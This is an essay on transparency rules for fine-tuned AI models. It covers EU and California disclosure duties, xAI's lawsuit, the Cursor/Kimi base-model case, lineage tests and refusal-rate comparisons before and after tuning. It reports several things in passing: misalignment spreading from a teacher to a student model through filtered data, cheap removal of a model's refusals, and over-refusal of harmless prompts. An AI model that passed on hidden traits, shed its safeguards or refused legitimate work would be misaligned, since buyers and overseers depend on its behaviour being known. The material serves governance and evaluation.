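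### What companies have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for completed EU templates in January 2026. They found four from smaller developers and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a similar but unlabelled document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the five documents on 242 points, such as whether the provider had given its name and whether a description was clear. They scored each point 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance. They then averaged the results into one score for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information was) and another for usefulness (how easily people could find, understand and act on it).

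| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

The results show that small developers can complete the form. Bielik's disclosure is the most relevant to developers who adapt existing models, because SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model. The disclosure lost points for sending readers to separate research papers for details of its public datasets. Microsoft left out the part on user data and answered a question about public data by saying it follows privacy laws.

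A developer can score well while telling readers little. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little detail about such data, so the company could score well without naming anyone whose work it used. The researchers also chose the scoring weights themselves, and one checked the other's scores instead of scoring the documents independently.

The search took place more than six months before the Commission could fine anyone, so it shows what companies did when they faced no immediate penalty. Providers of older models also had more time to comply. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in the same month that they were working to understand the requirements.

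OpenAI and xAI have posted summaries under California's law. Popular AI describes OpenAI's as one account of data across its systems, grouped into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. These groups are too broad to show which data OpenAI used to fine-tune a particular model. The law firm ECJ argues that a single summary for multiple systems may conflict with the law's text and purpose.

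Readers also have no easy way to check whether a summary is complete. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year period, as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A clinic that reads a summary on a seller's website can't challenge it in court as the plaintiffs could challenge Meta's list.

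### Naming the model that generated the data

Developers who fine-tune models often use one model to write training examples for another. The EU asks them to name the generating model, partly to help copyright holders and to reveal distillation. Experiments on what Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning provide a safety reason for naming it as well.

Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining answers, which contained only numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

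A teacher model could pass on harmful traits in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to innocent questions nearly 10% of the time, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher starts with the same weights as the student, and its trait comes from a small change Δ_T to those weights. If the matrix J describes how a small change in the weights affects the model's outputs, the teacher's outputs shift by about JΔ_T. One small training step to match those outputs (with squared error as the measure of the mismatch) changes the student's weights by

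Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, even if the training examples are unrelated to the trait. The argument does not apply to models with different starting weights, because they do not share the same J. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the calculation does not predict how strongly a trait will transfer.

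A person could read every number in the training data without finding a problem that came from the model that wrote them, but a reader who knew which model it was could test it or check for reported problems. This matters most when a developer fine-tunes a model on new examples written by an earlier version of it, because the two versions share a base model.

The EU template calls for the names of any models on the market that generated synthetic training data and for information about any other generating models, including a general description of their training data if known. It does not cover whether a generating model shares a base model with the new one or how the generating model behaved in tests. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose only whether they used synthetic data. A better rule would require them to report the exact version of the generating model and the base model it came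 from.

Even conscientious developers can get this entry wrong. Hugging Face left out the field for generating models on the market, put the information in the next field, and scored zero for the usefulness of that part of the form.

### Trade secrets

Developers object that a description of their data helps competitors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of property. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

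According to ECJ, an earlier version of California's bill required a description of each dataset, but legislators changed this to a high-level summary because a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. The European Commission likewise decided not to require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources.

The objection has some force for fine-tuning, since the choice of examples may be the main advantage of a firm that adapts a model, but naming a source seldom reveals that choice. A competitor who learned that the firm used physician letters would still have to find clinics willing to share theirs. Details of how the firm selected the letters, mixed them with other data and repeated them during training are more valuable, and the firm could give those to a regulator in confidence.

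Adapters may also want secrecy for reasons other than protecting their methods. Some developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, so an adapter that broke such terms would prefer not to name the model it used. AI researchers and advocacy groups have told the appeals court in xAI's case that withholding information about data can hide personal information and illegal material in it, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). It can also hide benchmark contamination, where a model trains on the questions later used to test it.

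### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that a law requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates its speech. Whether such a law survives a challenge can depend on how strictly the court examines it.

xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013. California would then have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. The state argues for an easier test because the summaries contain facts that help consumers choose between products. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called this "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

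District Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the law helps the public choose between xAI's model and a competitor's. Bernal therefore treated the summaries as likely commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding standard than xAI wanted. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, notes that this was still stricter than the review courts have traditionally given disclosure laws. Bernal cautioned that xAI might win as the case developed.

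xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the law remained in effect. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so a victory for California would not settle whether it is constitutional.

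In a climate disclosure case that month, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges take a similar approach to AI, a rule requiring adapters to report facts about their own data should be easier to defend than one requiring them to describe another company's data or predict harm.

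A closed list of questions would also help. AB 2013 requires documentation "including, but not limited to" its twelve items, which makes Forrest's question hard to answer.

### Privacy

A report could expose the people in the data, especially if the dataset is small. If the clinic-letter firm named a clinic in a small town and said its letters were about a rare illness, neighbours might guess who the patients were. The EU template does not require personal information in the summary, and AB 2013 lets developers give the number of data points in ranges. A rule could also let adapters describe a source by type when naming it would identify patients.

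That protection also makes it harder for patients to exercise their data protection rights, which the EU summary is partly meant to help people do. A patient who read only that the firm used "private medical letters" could not tell whether their own were among them. The clinics could tell the affected patients directly, without being named publicly.

### Listing every copyrighted work

An illustrator or author cannot learn from a summary of the data whether a developer used a particular work. A California bill, AB 412, was meant to provide that information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed the May 28, 2026 version, which it said would require developers to list the copyrighted works used in training.

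EFF (2026) called this effectively impossible. Developers cannot run mass automated searches of the US Copyright Office's records, and someone may register a work after the developer has searched. Photographs and newspaper articles may appear in group registrations with little information about each item. A single website can contain millions of posts with no reliable sign of who owns them. EFF also warned that the bill would burden independent developers who modify existing models.

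These are strong objections to a complete list, and a Senate committee amended the bill significantly in response to concerns about cost and feasibility. In the version of June 11, developers would have searched only when a copyright owner asked and supplied a registration number. They would then have had 30 days to report which of the owner's works they had found in their training data. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), artists can otherwise find out only by filing a lawsuit, which many cannot afford.

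Opponents still objected to the penalties. A developer could owe $1,000 for each day its reply was late. The bill's author agreed to give developers 30 days' notice to correct a violation before an owner could sue. But the bill stalled in a Senate committee on August 13, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*.

Searching on request is more practical for developers who adapt a model than for those who build the base model. The clinic-letter firm could search its 26,000 letters in minutes. The bill would have limited the search to records the firm held, so it would not have had to examine the base model's data. But the bill would have required developers to keep the requests but not the training data, so a developer that had deleted its data could have answered every request by reporting that it had found nothing.

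## Recording the base model and what was done to it

A modification record states which model a developer started from and how the developer changed it, information that even a full description of the training data can leave out. A small developer's record can fit on one page, because the developer already has most of the facts it requires. The EU has a standard form that covers many of the same facts, but few developers who fine-tune existing models have to complete it, and voluntary documentation is uneven. Outsiders can often identify an undisclosed base model if they have the fine-tuned model's weights, but less reliably if they can only send it questions.

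### How the base of Cursor's coding model became known

In March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes software for writing code, launched a model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open-weight model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by inspecting the traffic from Cursor's program. One request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Customers might not have found out if Cursor had chosen a different internal name.

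Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised partnership with a hosting company. But the base model's licence requires attribution, and VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had originally complied.

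Composer 2 became an example in a congressional investigation of US products that use Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that two House committee chairmen examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns Cursor. In their November 20 report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen warn that companies can download, adapt and rename a model, then put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

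Payment records are a poor guide to this use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, including one that powers an assistant handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese model developer.

A buyer might want to know the base model for several reasons. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, so finding out late could be expensive. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) also reports that the committees cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

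The chairmen want the country to build American alternatives to Chinese models. A Chinese base model does not by itself make a product unsafe, and the chairmen acknowledge that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Their proposals for a model sourcing standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product, would help buyers trace a base model from any country.

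### The fields of a modification record

A useful record needs eight entries. The clinic-letter firm's might look like this:

| Field | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Exact name and release of the 8-billion-parameter chat model, with a hash of its files |
| Method | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, rank 32, one pass through the data |
| Weights changed | LoRA module on the attention layers, merged into the model before sale |
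| Computation | At most 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Objective or reward | Predict each physician's letter token by token; no reward |
| Merged models | None |
| Refusal training | No refusal examples added |
| Date and version | Version 1.0, April 2026 |

The first entry, the base model, lets buyers check whether their products might have inherited a flaw discovered in it. The developer should give the exact release, because the raw and chat versions of a model can have nearly the same name even though only the chat version has been trained to refuse requests. It may not be possible to identify the release later. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that uses a tuned model's weights to identify its base model, but the tool reports a tie when the tuned model matches both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B.

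The method determines what else the report should include. A developer who trains a model on feedback should describe the reward, while one who edits the weights directly may have no training data to report.

Readers need to know which weights changed so that they can tell whether the developer tested the model it sells. A developer can detach a separate LoRA module or swap it for another after testing. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that updated all of the model's weights, and a change like that can't be detached or swapped.

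The computation entry lets a regulator apply a threshold. If the base model accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's computing, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot did. That is about nine times the EU threshold, which is one third of the computing used to train the base model. A company that did this and released the model in the EU would probably count as a provider and have to name the base model in its public summary of training content.

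For reinforcement learning, the reward may be the most informative entry. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code, but also good communication and coding style, and it penalised habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. It added some rewards during training after noticing unwanted behaviour, such as long passages of reasoning in the code's comments. Another penalty discouraged the model from spending too much effort on easy tasks:

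C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines measures of effort such as the number of reasoning tokens and tool calls, and k and q control the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 points for the first three units of effort and another 2 for the next five, so extra effort is penalised most on short tasks. A public record would not need the formula, but it should mention that the developer penalised effort, because a buyer might otherwise not think to test whether the model skips checks on tasks that look easy.

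Merging combines the weights of several models, usually ones that share a base. In a common version, the merged weights are

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

where B is the shared base, W₁ and W₂ are two tuned versions of it, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to include. Merging requires no training, so the developer could truthfully report zero FLOP while mixing in a model that someone had tuned to comply with harmful requests. The record should therefore name every model in the merge and its share.

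Developers should record whether they added, removed or repeated any training that affects what the model refuses. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes how an estimated $4,400 of work cut one Chinese model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A developer who deliberately lowers a model's refusal rate can report doing so without running a test. Finally, the date and version number let a buyer match the record to the model in use.

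To protect trade secrets, a developer could publish the name of each reward and give the exact weightings only to a regulator.

### Changes that users would not expect

US consumer protection law may give companies another reason to disclose what they trained a model to do. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business conduct. Under the proposed statement, a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts an AI system's outputs to serve an ideological objective it has not disclosed. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that this would apply even if the company made the change to comply with a state law.

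A company could avoid liability through "clear, conspicuous, and adequate disclosure", according to McDonald Hopkins' *The FTC wants your AI to tell the truth*. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that ordinary mistakes would not count as deception and that the FTC does not object to blocking illegal content. A company that trained a model to refuse requests for malware would therefore face little legal risk, but the risk might be greater for one that quietly trained it to favour a political position.

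The proposal has limited relevance to fine-tuning records. It concerns steering, so it would probably not have required Cursor to name its base model. A line in a technical record might also not count as conspicuous, and the company would have to tell ordinary users in the product itself. The proposal is also part of a dispute over state AI laws, since the FTC argues that federal law overrides those that conflict with its policy. Public comments closed on July 31.

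### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) already includes a form with space for much of the modification record. The code is voluntary, and providers can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must document all the information listed on the form before they release a model, though they may use another layout.

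The *Model Documentation Form* specifies who may see each item. Companies that build the model into their own AI systems receive the items meant for them without asking. The AI Office can request the items meant for it when it needs them for its work, and national authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
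|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release date and base models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses, and any use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File hash or other proof of authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of weights | At least two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Training steps, objective and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broad types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
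| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training computation | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

An adapter that becomes a provider uses the "model dependencies" entry to list the names and versions of the general-purpose models it modified. It would describe its method and reward in the section on the training process, for which the form recommends 400 words. It would also report the computation it used for tuning.

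The form has no separate entries for which weights changed, the proportions of a merge or changes to refusal training. A developer that adapts a model could include these in the description of the training process, but companies building on the model would not receive that description. They also would not automatically receive the file hash, which they could use to check that they had downloaded the right model. The entry for base models covers only those already on the market, so a developer that started from an unreleased model could write "N/A".

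Signatories must update the documentation when a model changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. They must normally answer a company's request for further necessary information within 14 days. The *Transparency Chapter* encourages signatories to consider publishing the form but does not require them to. A clinic using finished software would usually have no right to see the form, since the clinic does not build AI systems.

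### What model cards contain in practice

Outside these legal duties, most people who download a model rely on its card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Almost all had a card, but far fewer had a use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model.

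| Item | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The researchers judged safety content by searching for keywords, which probably makes the cards look better than they are. Their keyword list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that only praised a model's coding capabilities could therefore be among the 256 counted as covering those dangers.

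A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords its card contained, whichever type of curve the researchers fitted. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. However, all 500 models were popular, so the study cannot show whether widely used models have better cards than obscure ones.

Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contain general warnings, for example that a model may produce harmful content, but don't explain what the developer tested. Developers also rarely disclose in any standard way which other models shaped theirs through synthetic data, distillation or AI feedback. Less popular models often lack basic information about their origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research that found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no stated parent model. Hugging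 Face makes this information optional and does not check it.

### A safety card with the model's lineage

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. Its section on lineage covers the base model and version, any further pretraining and any merging. It also lists models that influenced the new one without contributing weights, for example by writing training examples or scoring answers, and the share of training data that came from them.

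Another section covers each stage of training that shaped the model's behaviour, and whether people or another AI model provided the feedback. If an AI model did, the developer names it and states how much of its feedback people checked. This would help a buyer find out whether two products that refuse the same requests learned to do so from the same model, and so may share blind spots.

The developer then reports how the model responded to misuse. The tests include direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, conversations that escalate over several turns and deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. A sample entry reads "Refuses 95% of direct requests". For a tuned model, that figure is hard to interpret without the base model's refusal rate. The template has a box for developers who compared the two models, but they can tick it without giving the base model's result.

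The most useful part for people who modify the model may be the notice to them that the test results apply only to the original release. They must update or replace the card, mark which sections remain valid, and repeat at least some safety tests after any fine-tuning.

The full template, which includes questions about subjects such as legal advice and child safety, is much longer than a small adapter needs. It also sorts training computation into three bands, the lowest covering everything below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the clinic-letter firm would tick the same box as a developer who used a million times more computation. A rule could instead combine the lineage section with the eight-entry record and leave most of the other questions to original developers.

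### Use policies and permissive licences

A use policy may have little legal force if the licence lets people use the model however they like. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the models had permissive licences. The most common, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute a work, and the researchers argue that its terms rule out further restrictions on use. Open-source licences must not discriminate between fields of activity. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 and separately bans its use in weapons research could therefore struggle to enforce the ban.

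Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a usage policy on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that users could find only by following a link. Even if a court would enforce the policy, Alibaba might never find out that someone had broken it.

Chae and colleagues propose adapting Apache 2.0 for AI models by attaching the use policy and replacing the copyright notice with the model card. People who pass on Apache-licensed work must keep its notices, so this change could require them to include the card with each copy, though it would not stop someone who ignores licences. Chae and colleagues also doubt that copyright protects model weights. That doubt weakens licences that depend on copyright, but their version also covers other rights.

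A developer who adapts a base model should record that model's licence and use policy, because some of the terms may still apply to the adapted model. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, come under both a permissive licence and the licences of the models DeepSeek started from. A buyer who didn't know which base model was used would not know which terms to follow.

### Checking a claim about lineage

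A file hash is the simplest way to check a base model's identity. It is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. If a developer records the base model's hash with an adapter, anyone can confirm which release the developer meant. But fine-tuning and compression both alter the file, so comparing hashes cannot show that one model was derived from another.

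A digital signature shows who issued a record and whether anyone has altered it since. Chae and colleagues suggest signing model cards and having hosting sites carry lineage information forward to each modified version. A dishonest developer could still sign a false record. A signature from a fine-tuning service would be stronger evidence, because the service itself loaded the original model and produced the modified one.

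When there is no trustworthy record of a model's base, researchers can compare its weights with those of a possible base model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, while separately trained models have very different weights, even if they have the same architecture. Bin Adil and Aamir compare a sample of the weights at the same positions in both models, along with several broader statistical patterns. For a model with 7 billion weights, their tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

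They tested the tool on 15 models whose developers had documented their origins. It correctly identified the parent of all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated or wrongly paired models. The test was small, and the true rate of false matches could be almost 3% even with no errors in 107 independent comparisons. The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, and in one case its estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions.

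A false match can harm a company before anyone has checked the accusation. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's published analysis disappeared, and no neutral party was able to repeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore made their tool report uncertain results as uncertain and describe a match as consistent with descent from another model, not as proof of it.

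Tests of weights do not detect distillation, because a distilled model copies another model's behaviour but not its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which presents another such test, therefore counts distilled models as unrelated to the models they copy. A developer can also disguise the weights, and researchers have defeated fingerprints that others had considered robust.

Outsiders cannot examine the weights of a closed product such as Composer 2, so they have to compare its answers with those of the suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same unpredictable beginnings of sentences and calculate

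μ = (prompts on which both models choose the same next token) / (all prompts)

They then compare this figure with the agreement between the suspect and several unrelated models. Suppose the suspect matches its alleged parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the most similar unrelated model on 480. That gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the test would indicate that the suspect descends from the alleged parent.

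Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. Between 5 and 10 of every 100 accusations based on it would therefore be false, which is too many for a regulator to impose a fine on this evidence alone. The result also depends on which unrelated models are used for comparison, since two models trained on similar text may often agree without being related.

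Nikolić and colleagues warn that the test may fail after heavy fine-tuning, which could be a problem for a model like Composer 2. The largest models they tested had 4 billion weights, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. They also assumed that whoever adapted the model was not trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption for a newer method that also needs only the suspect model's written answers.

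Another test can be run using the original developer's records. Later training examples influence a finished language model more than earlier ones, so *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) checks whether a suspect model's behaviour correlates with the order of the original training examples. An independently trained model should show no such correlation. The test works only if the original developer recorded that order and will let an investigator use it.

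Similar methods work for image generators. In an experiment in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), the true base was the closest match for 10 of 12 saved versions of fine-tuned models. In all four training runs, though, the models were further from their base after 4,000 steps than after 250. The method compares a model with known bases, so a central list of models would help.

These tests are good enough to help an investigator decide which records to demand. Hosting sites could also run them on uploads whose stated parent model looks wrong and ask the uploader to explain. The tests are a poor substitute for a declaration from the developer, who knows the parent model and can name it in one line.

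### The argument that nobody reads disclosures

Even accurate records are useless if nobody consults them. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform the people they are meant to help. As Chae and colleagues summarise their argument, privacy notices and nutrition labels burden companies, crowd out more useful information and can reduce competition. They may also widen inequality, because educated people benefit most from them.

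Chae and colleagues reply that these problems mainly affect individual consumers, while the readers of model cards are developers with technical knowledge. The Cursor case partly supports them. One developer inspected the program's network traffic, and the resulting post drew 2.6 million views. Most customers don't have to read a record themselves if a few experts do and publicise anything troubling.

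But among the 500 models in their own survey, those with fuller cards did not attract more downloads, which is a reason to doubt that technical users care much about documentation. Users may care more about price and performance, or may have no better-documented model to choose. The reply also does not cover staff at the clinics that buy the letter-drafting tool, who are unlikely to know what a LoRA module is.

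Drafters can respond by keeping the record short and requiring a format that software can read. When someone finds a flaw in a base model, a company could then automatically search the records of all its AI products, even if no employee had read them. For the clinics, the firm could put two sentences in the product that name the base model and warn that the tool might repeat parts of patients' letters.

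## Reporting evaluations before and after fine-tuning

A modification record shows a buyer how a developer changed a model, but only tests can show how the change affected the model's behaviour. Models differ widely before anyone tunes them, so a score for the tuned model alone reveals little about the tuning. The developer should run the same tests on the base and tuned models and report both sets of results. A small developer can do this with a few hundred prompts. The original developer has to test how dangerous the model could become if someone tuned it to cause harm.

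### Why one score is not enough

A refusal rate measured only after fine-tuning doesn't show how much the tuning changed the model. Suppose a developer reports that its fine-tuned model refuses 30% of harmful requests. If the original model refused 98%, fine-tuning removed most of its refusals. But some models refuse few harmful requests to begin with, and fine-tuning one of those may have left its refusals unchanged. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open-weight chat model, complied as released with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests.

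Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless data. Llama-3.2-1B gave more harmful answers on average afterwards, but Qwen-3-4B, which had given many before tuning, gave fewer.

The comparison is fair only if both models run under the same settings, including temperature and system prompt. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that the Llama models had a higher average harmfulness score at the higher of two temperatures, so a developer could hide some damage by testing the tuned model at a lower temperature than the original. An adapter who sells a model with a custom system prompt should test twice, once with the same prompt on both models to isolate the effect of training, and once with the tuned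 model set up as customers will use it.

The same researchers also repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. In the most extreme case, the tuned model complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. A firm that retrains its model every month therefore cannot assume that last month's results still apply. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests after a material change to the training data, the training method or the model's tools. The variation between seeds suggests that even a routine rerun needs a short test.

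### What to measure

The clinic-letter firm could cover six kinds of result:

| Measure | What the firm would test |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Doctors rate letters drafted by each model without knowing which wrote them |
| Harmful answers given | Both models receive the same harmful requests |
| Harmless requests refused | Both models receive harmless requests that sound risky, such as drafting a letter about an overdose |
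| Dangerous capabilities | Nothing itself; it cites the original developer's tests |
| Bias | Both models draft letters from the same case notes with the patient's sex or name changed |
| Errors in the field of use | Both models draft letters from notes with known doses and allergies |

A report should count harmful answers separately from refusals, because a model can respond safely without refusing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a check for refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a Meta model that rates answers as safe or unsafe. The two methods gave conflicting results on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, or about 11%. In 92% of those cases, the answer contained no recognised refusal, but Llama Guard rated it safe. For example, if someone asks how much of a drug would be fatal, a model might explain the danger and suggest whom to call. A count of refusals would treat that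 answer as a failure.

Safety evaluations should include harmless requests because, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out, a model that refuses everything does well on every safety metric. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for harmful and harmless prompts side by side. On the FORTRESS test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the harmful prompts but only 55.1% on the harmless ones, which suggests it refused many legitimate requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the opposite problem, scoring 36.0% on the harmful prompts and 98.5% on the harmless ones.

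The choice of harmful prompts can change the result just as much. All nine models on the card scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 98.6%. A buyer could not tell from that score alone how the model did on FORTRESS. An adapter should therefore include some difficult prompts, since weakened refusals may fail on those first.

Task performance helps readers interpret the safety scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned some models to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and some of them also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A reader who saw only the safety score would think the model had become dangerous, when it had mostly stopped giving useful answers outside its task.

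### A worked comparison

Suppose the clinic-letter firm gives both models the same 500 harmful requests. The base model refuses 490, or 98%, and the tuned model refuses 455, or 91%. The loss is 7 percentage points. But the 500 prompts are only a sample of the harmful requests people might make, so the firm should also report how uncertain that figure is. If it treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error is

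SE = √(0.98 × 0.02 / 500 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 500) ≈ 0.014

The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 10 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the 7-point loss. The loss is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

However, the samples are not really independent, because both models answered the same prompts. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the prompts on which the models behaved differently:

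| | Tuned model refuses | Tuned model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model refuses | 453 | 37 |
| Base model complies | 2 | 8 |

If b is the number of prompts that only the base model refused, c the number that only the tuned model refused, and n the total, the standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 37, c = 2 and n = 500, the interval narrows to between 4.6 and 9.4 points.

Pairing the results helps only a little here because the base model almost never complied, but it helps more when the base model complies more often. Suppose refusals fell from 70% to 65%. Treating the results as independent samples gives an interval of about −1 to 11 points for the drop, so the firm could argue that tuning might have had no effect. If 35 prompts had changed from refusal to compliance and 10 the other way, the paired interval would run from about 2 to 8 points, which is strong evidence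 that tuning weakened refusals.

Pairing also gives the firm a list of 37 prompts to read. If 30 of them concern prescription drugs, the firm knows which refusals to strengthen before it sells the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a similar answer-by-answer comparison to decide whether a modified model is legally new.

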